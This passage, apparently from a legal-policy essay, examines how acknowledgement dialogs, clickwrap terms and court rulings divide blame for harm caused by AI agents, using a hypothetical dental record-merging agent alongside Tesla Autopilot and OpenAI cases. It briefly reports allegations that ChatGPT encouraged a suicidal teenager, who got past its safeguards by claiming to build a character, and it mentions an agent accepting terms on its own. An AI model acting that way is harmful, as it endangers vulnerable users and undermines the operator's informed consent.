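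Coaching is harder to prevent. The FCA's 2022 document describes a woman who failed a test for a mini-bond, a high-risk loan to a company. The seller phoned and told her how to fill in the form to be accepted. She invested and lost £80,000 when the company collapsed. An AI platform's sales staff could coach operators in the same way, and so could a colleague who has already passed. An operator could also have an AI system answer the questions, which is easy if the system already controls the browser. The platform can keep its own agent out of the test but can't stop someone from using another. Fresh questions make copied answers less useful. Planted requests help more, because they arrive during ordinary work, when operators aren't expecting a test.

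Companies will also object to the cost. Writing and updating fifteen questions is a modest expense, but losing customers is a bigger one. When the FCA tried out a form that made people state why they qualified as wealthy or experienced investors, 77 per cent completed the exercise. Some of those who drop out may be people who shouldn't have the permission, but others will just be busy. This is a good reason to limit checks to permissions that can cause permanent damage or harm third parties. Nobody should have to take a quiz to clear out holiday pictures, which a bin can keep recoverable, or to ask about a blood thinner, where a good first sentence in the answer is enough.

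The FCA's experiments also offer some support for doing more than adding a tick box. The design most like an acknowledgement dialog made people tick a button to confirm that they understood they could lose all their money, and 37 per cent of them went on to open a summary of the risks. With a message that addressed people personally, 69 per cent did. However, opening a summary is not the same as understanding it, and the FCA did not test the exact form of its final warning.

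The most troubling objection is that a good test makes it easier to blame the operator. After an accident, a platform could cite the manager's correct answer about the two Ana Silvas as proof that the manager knew better. The answer would be more convincing than a click, and to some extent it should be, since the manager did know that similar accounts can belong to two people. But it shows only what the manager knew that day about that kind of case, not whether the manager had time to check or whether the prompt displayed the allergy. A manager without that time or information would be a moral crumple zone, and the certificate could hide this.

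A platform can limit the danger by stating on the certificate what the test covered and by promising not to treat a pass as permission to leave out a safeguard. The check also produces evidence of what the platform knew. If its planted requests show that managers who passed still approve one bad merge in three, the platform knew before any patient was harmed that a pass would not reliably prevent bad merges.

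## Recording agreement: what a clickwrap proves

A comprehension check records what the manager knew about mistaken merges on a particular day. Most platforms have only a record that somebody using the account once clicked to accept the terms of service. That click can create a contract even if the person never opened the terms. After an accident, a platform may also want to use the click to show that the person knew about the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of that.

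### How a click binds

Courts judge agreement by people's actions rather than their private thoughts. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out the test for online contracts under California law. The screen must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the person must then do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. The person doesn't have to read the terms or even see the notice, as long as a reasonably prudent internet user would have seen it.

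Lawyers sort online contracts by what the person has to do:

| Type | What the person does | What courts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Uses a site that links to its terms somewhere | Refuse to enforce it |
| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or buys, next to a line saying that this accepts the linked terms | Decide by the details of the screen |
| Clickwrap | Presses "I agree" or ticks a box | Enforce it |
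| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the whole text before the button works | Enforce it |

The best-known refusal is *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), from the federal appeals court in New York. Netscape offered a free program that people downloaded by pressing a button. A request to agree to a licence was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. Some users later sued, alleging that the program collected information about their downloads. Netscape tried to use the licence to send them to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The court refused because a reasonably prudent person would not have known that the licence existed.

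Katherine Chabolla's case was closer. In January 2020 she bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. ClassPass paused its charges when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued after it resumed them. ClassPass wanted arbitration under its terms, which were mentioned on three of the screens she had clicked through. On the first, the notice was in small grey type underneath a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at. The second had the words "By signing up you agree", but its button was labelled "Continue". The third had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now".

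Two of the three judges held that she had never agreed, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented, saying three notices and three clicks were enough. He predicted that tiny differences between websites would now produce opposite results, and that companies would turn to clickwrap and scrollwrap for safety.

The first prediction soon came true when the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce another company's sign-in wrap in *Godun v. JustAnswer* in April 2025, although one judge urged the court to reconsider its approach, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, had just enforced one in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*. The law firm FKKS (2025) concludes in *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In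 Wrap Agreements* that the look of the sign-up screen probably decides such cases.

In April 2026 a federal trial judge in California ruled for ClassPass, against a different customer who had seen similar screens. One difference was that her first screen had the heading "Sign up". In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman shows that a strict judge could have found fault with every screen in that case too. He also complains that the judge kept describing what consumers expect without citing evidence. He advises companies to use clickwrap.

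A click counts as agreement to terms only if the screen says that clicking means agreeing. On this reasoning, a manager who presses "I understand and accept the risk" in the dental platform's warning dialog does not accept a limit on the platform's liability that the dialog never mentioned. The platform would have to rely on the sign-up screen for that limit, but the sign-up click, perhaps two years older, is no evidence that anybody told the manager about lost allergy notes.

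### How little people read

Courts enforce clickwrap more readily than a bare link because it makes agreement clearer, but it doesn't make people more likely to read the terms. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) summarises research on how often people read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites in 2007. Fewer than one in 500 opened the terms, and those who did stayed for about 30 seconds on average. A related analysis found that clickwrap did not increase reading.

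Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also ran two experiments with an invented social network called NameDrop. In the first, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), 543 American undergraduates thought they were joining a real service. Seventy-four per cent used a button that let them accept the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93 per cent agreed to them. The median time was 14 seconds, enough to read about sixty words at an ordinary speed.

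The terms included a clause under which users gave the network their first-born child, and another about passing data to employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-eight per cent of the students missed these clauses. According to the consumer law scholar Jeff Sovern, nine students raised concerns about the child clause but still signed up.

The second experiment, in 2017, involved 500 Americans aged 50 or over. The privacy policy, which 77.6 per cent of them skipped, allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time. The terms required a kidney or other "redundant organ" as payment, and 83.4 per cent accepted them. In a separate survey, 65 per cent of Americans over 50 had said they read privacy policies.

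Some of these people may have seen the clause and treated it as a joke. The researchers had told the older group that they were testing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so the stakes seemed low. But the software shoppers were making real choices with their own money, and they read even less.

Screen design probably contributes. In *The Clickwrap as Platform Governance*, Obar and Magalashvili (2021) examined the sign-up screens of 50 services. All 50 had a colourful button for accepting, but none had one for opening the policies, which were nearly always behind a link in smaller type. Only 13 had a separate tick box, so most of these screens would be closer to what the Ninth Circuit calls a sign-in wrap than to a clickwrap. Obar and Magalashvili call the designs manipulative, but they counted features and did not measure how people responded.

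An experiment by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also describe, did compare responses to a linked policy and a displayed one. Almost 80 per cent of the 64 people who saw only a tick box and a link never opened the policy. People shown its 451 words on screen looked at it for nearly a minute, about half the time needed to read it. A platform that wants people to notice a term should therefore print it on the screen and keep it short. That is feasible for one fact about merges, but hardly for a whole contract.

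### What people think they have agreed to

People who haven't read a contract tend to assume that it binds them. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (2014), Tess Wilkinson-Ryan reports that most people think accepting standard terms means less than accepting negotiated ones, yet still hold the customer to both. She argues that extra disclosures can do harm, because even a disclosure that nobody reads can lead people to blame the customer afterwards. Roseanna Sommers found in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that many people think a person who agreed because of a lie has still consented.

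*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) studies how people respond when a written contract contradicts what the seller told them. American consumer law often protects buyers in such cases, but participants tended to think the signed contract still bound the buyer. Fine print also made people who had been deceived less inclined to complain or take legal action. Participants mostly judged hypothetical cases, so the results don't show how many real customers give up valid claims.

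This effect would help a platform even if no court would enforce its terms. Suppose a salesperson tells the dental manager that the agent "never loses a record", while the terms make no such promise. After the merge, the manager finds the clause, feels foolish and doesn't call a lawyer. This also hurts the platform, which may not hear about the fault that destroyed the records.

### How AI companies use their terms

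AI companies' terms contain several kinds of clause that protect the company. A disclaimer denies that the company promised anything. OpenAI's terms, for example, have users acknowledge that they use the service "at your sole risk". Anthropic's terms contain the cap and the indemnity described earlier, and the cap comes to $120 for a consumer who pays $20 a month. Rules of conduct let the company argue later that the customer broke the contract. All of these clauses depend on somebody having agreed to them, and the law restricts some of them whatever the customer clicked. EU law, for example, restricts contracts that exclude liability for harm.

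OpenAI cited its disclaimer and conduct rules in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The complaint, filed that August, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and offered to help write a suicide note.

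In *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, NBC News reports that OpenAI, in its November 2025 answer, attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to get around its safety measures. It quoted the "sole risk" clause, which also says that users will not rely on output as their only source of truth. It also argued that the family's claims are barred by Section 230, a US statute that largely shields online platforms from liability for content on them.

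Replying to the filing, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The terms fit this case poorly. The sentence about sources of truth deals with factual errors, but the parents' main complaint is about encouragement. In California, as in most places, minors can generally cancel their contracts, so a court may not hold a 16-year-old to a disclaimer. The suit also combines claims Adam could have brought himself with his parents' claim for their own loss, and his acceptance of the terms bears more directly on his claims than on theirs.

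The conduct rules could also count against OpenAI. Banning a use shows that the company foresaw it, and in product cases a seller usually has to allow for foreseeable misuse. The parental consent rule protects a child only if somebody asks the parent. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is also suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son in April 2026, said his family had not worried about ChatGPT at all, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

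OpenAI's strongest evidence is probably the conversations themselves. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly got around its safeguards. His parents say he did so easily, for instance by pretending that he was "building a character". Both sides can argue from the conversations without relying on the terms of service. A jury might see a hundred warnings that Adam ignored. It might also ask why the conversations continued after the first fifty, since the messages suggest that the software was detecting signs of danger.

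The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a single judge could take charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, in which case the stricter rules on defective products would not apply. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the terms protect OpenAI.

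Eight US states sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". As in the situation that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied, the alleged public message differs from the "sole risk" clause. But the states did not click to accept those terms, and they are unlikely to drop their claims out of embarrassment at not having read them.

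### The case for clickwrap

Without standard terms, a service with millions of customers would have to negotiate with each of them or insist that they all read the contract. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by OpenAI's count. If each had read its terms for 16 minutes, they would have spent about 187 million hours in total, mostly on matters such as refunds and account names. Skipping such a document is sensible. Limits on liability can also help a company offer a cheap or free service, and a company needs some way to ban abuse. As Scanlon argues about the gym waiver, a person who chooses not to read a document can still be bound by it if they should have understood what kind of document it was.

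Defenders of standard terms also argue that a few customers who read the terms can protect the rest. If a seller offers everyone the same contract and can't tell who reads it, a harsh clause will drive the readers to a competitor. If there are enough readers, the seller earns more by dropping the clause.

This argument works only if more customers read the terms than the software study found. One customer in 500 opened them, and stayed for half a minute, so a seller would hardly notice if all of those readers left. Some sellers must also offer better terms. All six AI services that Pandit and colleagues examined made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, so a careful reader who rejected that clause at one would have found it at the other five.

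One reader can matter if they have an audience. Pandit and colleagues read six sets of terms and published what they found, and journalists quoted OpenAI's clauses widely after its answer to the Raines. An operator can now also have an AI system pick out a contract's unusual clauses in a minute. If many people did this, companies might have to compete on their terms. But such criticism tends to come after something has gone wrong, and competition protects customers better than it protects patients, who don't choose which agent their dentist's practice uses.

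The defence therefore works well for clauses on prices, renewals and bans on abuse, but badly for a clause that makes an office manager pay for a patient's injury, because hardly anyone would expect that in the terms for a record-tidying tool.

### What to keep, and what it proves

If a dispute reaches court, the platform has to prove that the customer agreed. In *Chabolla*, ClassPass didn't produce the exact screens the customer had seen, only images that its marketing director described as substantially the same. Both sides accepted the images, so the judges could decide by looking at them. If the customer had disputed them, the court might first have had to establish what she saw. The 2026 ClassPass case depended on screens from 2019 and 2023. A platform should therefore keep every version of its screens for many years, including the phone layout, along with the terms in force at the time.

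For the dental practice, a good log of this kind would settle some questions and leave others open.

| What the platform wants to prove | Does the log prove it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody using this account pressed the button at a certain time | Yes |
| The manager pressed it | Only if nobody else uses the login |
| The practice accepted the terms | Usually, if the platform kept the screen and the manager could sign for the practice |
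| The manager read the terms | No, though a very short visit can show that they didn't |
| The manager understood what a merge could destroy | No |
| The patient accepted the risk | No |

The second row matters because small offices often share one login at the front desk, and an AI agent that controls a browser can press "I agree" itself. If the agent accepted updated terms while doing another task, the log could look the same as if the manager had read every word.

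The platform can improve the record by separating acceptance of the contract from the warning about merges, because a single "I agree" that covers both makes it harder to tell afterwards what anyone agreed to. It can ask the practice's owner to accept the contract, and show the manager a short statement about the danger of merges when the agent first requests write access. It can then store the manager's answers to the comprehension check with the exact wording of that statement.

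The log may also help the other side. A platform that times visits to its terms of service can see that most customers leave within seconds. After an accident, it would have trouble arguing that it had told the manager about the allergy notes through a warning on page nine of those terms.

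## How courts, statutes and jurors divide responsibility after harm

The dental platform's log may show what the practice agreed to. If the patient who had the allergic reaction sues, a court has to decide how much a warning shown to the manager counts against someone who never saw it or agreed to anything. Courts have decided few cases about warnings on AI systems. The most developed cases concern cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises, and in those the company has done better when the injured person was the driver than when it was someone else.

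### Cases in which warnings helped the company

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a news site about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT's replies included a statement that it could not open the link he had pasted, and then a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl was sceptical, found within a couple of hours that the accusation was false, and never published it.

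Judge Tracie Cason rejected the claim for several reasons. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about those that remained. He also admitted he had suffered no loss.

Walters had not seen or accepted any of these warnings, so consent can't explain the result. The warnings mattered because of their effect on Riehl, the only person who read the accusation. A false accusation does damage when people believe it, and Riehl didn't believe this one. If he had believed and repeated it, the disclaimers would have been a weaker defence.

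A merged dental chart is different because the dentist who reads it sees no disclaimer. To get the kind of protection OpenAI had, the platform would need to warn the dentist, for instance with a line on the chart saying that an AI agent merged it on Monday and nobody has confirmed the allergies.

In *Hsu v. Tesla*, the injured person was the operator. Justine Hsu said that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steered her car into the median of a city street in 2019, and that the airbag injured her face. Tesla replied that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury found no defect and awarded her nothing. Jurors later told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and that distraction was to blame.

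According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla also won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, in a suit over the death of another Tesla driver. Capriel (2025) reports in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* that the court did so because the widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. These drivers could all read their own screens and manuals. On the view that people who knowingly take a risk lose the right to complain, such claims are the easiest to reject.

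### The crash that killed a bystander

*Benavides v. Tesla* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving home at 62 miles per hour, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

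McGee had received many warnings. Before he could first use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, he had to switch it on while parked and accept its limits. Each time he used it after that, he saw a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. According to the electronic manual, Autosteer was only for highways and roads with limited access, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds before the crash. Most came early, and according to the court's summary of the facts, there were none between about 66 seconds and two seconds before impact.

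The car's records also showed that the warnings weren't working. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after a driver ignores its prompts. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

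Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing in part that it had warned McGee thoroughly. She let the failure-to-warn claim and the claim that Autopilot was badly designed go ahead. At that stage a judge has to read disputed evidence in favour of the people suing, so she decided only that a jury could reasonably find against Tesla. Her reasons, given in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), are relevant to most acknowledgement dialogs.

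Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. She pointed to the name "Autopilot", to chief executive Elon Musk's claim that cars using it were already safer than human drivers, and to a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. McGee had not relied on Musk's statements, but the test for an obvious danger is what a reasonable person would have known.

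McGee admitted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, but Bloom did not treat this as proof that he understood the risk. McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and a jury might conclude that he saw himself as a captain with a capable first mate. So he had accepted the duty to prevent harm without necessarily knowing how the system could fail. The dental manager was in the same position after pressing "I understand and accept the risk".

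Bloom then considered the messages on the car's display. Under Florida law, a warning has to make harmful consequences, such as serious injury or death, apparent. The messages covered what McGee should do but not what could happen if he didn't, so she considered them closer to instructions than to warnings. The dental platform's screen might be little better as a warning, because it listed the loss of records as a consequence but not harm to a patient.

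The manual mentioned injury and death, and its wording appeared accurate and clear to Bloom, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, because better wording would have made no difference. An exception applies when the maker is to blame for the warning going unread. An expert for the victims testified that the manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

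Benavides and Angulo had not bought the car, driven it or seen any of its messages. Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over a warning that someone else should have received. In one case, a worker sued a paint manufacturer for not telling the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could cause breathing problems for people nearby. A duty to warn an operator can therefore exist partly to protect people the operator might hurt.

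She did dismiss a separate claim that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because it required the injured people themselves to have relied on what Tesla said, and they had not. Dental patients would probably face the same obstacle if they sued over a salesperson's promise to the manager that the agent never loses a record. They could still sue over a bad design or a missing warning.

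### What the verdict cost

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at about $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for Benavides's parents, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), which leaves about $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own share:

- 33 per cent of $59 million is about $19.5 million
- 33 per cent of $70 million is $23.1 million

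Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $242.6 million. McGee's share of the compensation was about $86.4 million, but the verdict didn't require him to pay it because he had settled with the victims before the trial.

The driver's responsibility therefore cut the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds, but it did not protect Tesla from punitive damages nearly five times as large as its share of the compensation. It would have mattered far more if McGee had been the one hurt and had sued, because in most states a driver who is 67 per cent at fault recovers nothing, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

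Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

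The parties disagree about which figure to triple when calculating the cap. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, far above the actual award, while three times Tesla's share is about $128 million. Tesla argues for using only its share, and also says that the US Constitution limits the award to the net compensation it owes.

| Possible outcome of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
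|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | none | $42.6m |
| Judgment for Tesla | none | none | none |

Tesla has a serious case that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, he drove that road every week, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had looked up. Both sides agreed before trial that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Tesla also says that no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and an expert for the victims accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

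The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that a verdict this large will make companies abandon features that save lives. A maker might well hesitate to add a safety feature that exposes it to damages it would otherwise avoid. But Benavides's family and Angulo argued not only that the car should have braked, but also that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for and monitored drivers' attention more closely. Tesla already had a record of 23 strikeouts, and keeping a driver like McGee from restarting Autopilot after the fifth or tenth would have been a modest change, though it is less certain that it would have prevented this crash.

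The jury heard arguments about both the design and the warnings, and the 33 per cent of fault it assigned to Tesla doesn't show how much each counted. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if the evidence fails to support even one of the theories the jury considered. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, a mistake about the warnings alone could undo the verdict, and *Benavides* would be a weaker guide for platforms than the size of the verdict suggests.

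### What European law asks before harm

The European Union's AI Act mainly sets duties that apply before an accident. It divides these duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The dental platform would be a provider and the practice a deployer. Someone sorting their own holiday pictures is neither, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use.

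Four articles matter most for non-expert operators:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Do what they can to make sure staff know enough about AI, considering their training and the people the system will affect |
| 13, transparency | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply clear instructions that cover the system's limits, foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, and how people should oversee it |
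| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist trusting it too readily, override it and stop it |
| 26, use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs for at least six months |

Article 4 covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. It sets no test and requires no certificate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and itself to encourage AI literacy, which would require much less of companies. Articles 13, 14 and 26 belong to the high-risk rules, which a later amendment postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

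None of these duties passes to an individual who clicks a button. Article 26 would require the practice to choose a competent overseer and give that person time and authority. Article 14 would require the platform to make oversight possible. A manager with one approval button for four hundred merges could not override an individual merge, so the platform would have trouble showing that it had met Article 14, however clear its instructions were. The practice also can't make up for a missing stop button by training its manager.

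All this assumes that the agent counts as high-risk. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching these high-risk duties, but it gives injured patients no compensation, which Europeans have to seek under other laws.

### What European law does after harm

The most important of these is the revised Product Liability Directive, which governs claims for harm caused by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have to write it into their own laws by that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

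A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider its labels and instructions when they decide this, but recital 31, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the directive, states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the American rule that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. The recital also treats some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine user losing concentration.

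Under these rules, a maker must expect some drivers to lose concentration, so McGee's lapse would not by itself show that the car was safe enough. If a court found Autopilot defective, Tesla could owe the victims the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person, though Tesla could try to recover part of the money from McGee. The directive has no counterpart to American punitive damages.

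The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation, so an operator's acknowledgement of a risk can count against the operator's own claim. For example, if a defective agent destroyed somebody's private photographs, the directive would cover the loss of the data, but the maker could argue that the owner had read a clear warning and switched off the bin. The maker could not make that argument against a patient who never saw the screen.

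Under Article 15, a company may not limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, so a clause capping damages at a few months' fees would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The ban protects only the injured person, so a platform that has paid a patient could still try to use an indemnity clause against the dental practice. National contract law would decide whether that clause was valid.

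The directive also makes it easier for injured people to get evidence. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist, and that Judge Bloom later sanctioned the company. In Europe, a company that withheld such data could face the presumption of a defect. Breaching mandatory safety rules, which may include those of the AI Act, can lead to the same presumption if the rules exist to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

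Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for work, so the practice could not claim for its lost records. It also doesn't treat information as a product. If a chatbot wrongly tells somebody to stop taking a blood thinner, the directive doesn't make clear whether the harm came from defective software or from mere information.

### Dividing fault by percentage

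American law more often asks a jury to assign each party a percentage of responsibility, as in *Benavides*. A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI act, applies this method to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Because the rule divides responsibility between companies, an employee's click on a warning would matter only as evidence of what one of those companies did.

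Percentages of responsibility depend on who assigns them, and some people want to blame the AI system. A jury can't make an AI system pay, so Nguyen and colleagues tested where its share of the blame goes. They gave each of 199 American adults two of four short stories about accidental harm involving AI. In one, an AI system deletes important business data from a shared server after the server's manager ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

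Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again without it. Of the 190 people whose answers passed a check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) had at first assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. In the data-loss story, 37 per cent of the answers assigned it some fault.

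What happened to that blame depends on the comparison. In one example, participants began with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. There are three ways they might have gone on:

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
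| Blame moves towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should be responsible for everything its AI does, as an employer is for an employee, the last two answers both move blame onto the wrong people. By that standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) moved blame to the victim, the user or both. If it is fair to increase everyone's share in proportion, only the last answer shifts blame, and 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) did so.

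The lower figure is better evidence that people blame victims and users more when they can't assign blame to the AI, because the higher one also counts participants who kept the same proportions among the remaining parties. Even the lower figure may include some noise, since people who divide 100 points twice won't always give the same answer. Participants also worked alone, online and from short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence, argue with one another and fill in a verdict form that would not list the AI.

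Every participant who read the data-loss story learned about the ignored emails, so the study doesn't show how much those warnings raised the victim's share. It also didn't compare people who had clicked on a warning with people who hadn't. Whether "I understand and accept the risk" makes jurors harsher on an operator is still an open question, which the same method could easily test. The results do fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because people who can't blame the machine often blame a person near it.

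Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Jurors who knew about such a rule might be tempted to invent fault in a rich company. To test this, researchers asked participants to divide the fault a third time after learning how their percentages would affect the money. Among people who had learned about a rule with a threshold that changes who pays, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 answers from the others. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Joint liability also doesn't help a victim when the blame has moved to the victim.

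### The dental case under each rule

The patient's claim and the practice's claim need separate answers, because the manager's click affects them differently.

| Case or rule | The patient's claim for the allergic reaction | The practice's claim for its lost records |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | The warning gives little protection, because the dentist who relied on the chart never saw it | The manager's knowledge that merges can go wrong weakens the claim |
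| *Hsu* | Little help to the platform, since the patient was not the operator | A clear warning that the manager ignored could defeat the claim |
| *Benavides* | The click may raise the practice's share of the fault, but the platform can still owe its own | The practice's share may reduce its claim or end it |
| EU AI Act | No compensation; fines are possible if the agent is high-risk | No compensation |
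| EU Product Liability Directive | The platform owes the full sum if the agent was defective, whatever the manager clicked | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2026 rule | Doesn't apply, because the claim isn't about discrimination | Doesn't apply |

These are predictions, and a court could see the facts differently. The platform would do better in a case like *Benavides* if it had asked about each doubtful merge and named the allergy, and worse if its records showed that managers usually approve such merges within two seconds.

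The platform's bill can vary a good deal depending on who takes on the agent's share of the blame. Suppose the patient loses $100,000, each party pays only its own share, and a juror first assigns 60 per cent of the blame to the practice (the manager and the dentist together), 20 per cent to the platform and 20 per cent to the agent. Without the agent, the platform would owe $40,000 if it took on all of the agent's blame, $25,000 if both remaining shares grew in proportion, and $20,000 if all of the agent's blame moved to the practice.

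The difference would matter to the patient if the practice had no money or insurance. With the platform 25 per cent responsible, a patient in such a state might collect only $25,000. Under joint liability, the patient could collect the whole $100,000 from the platform, which would then have to pursue the practice for the rest. Under the European directive, the patient could do the same if the agent was defective.

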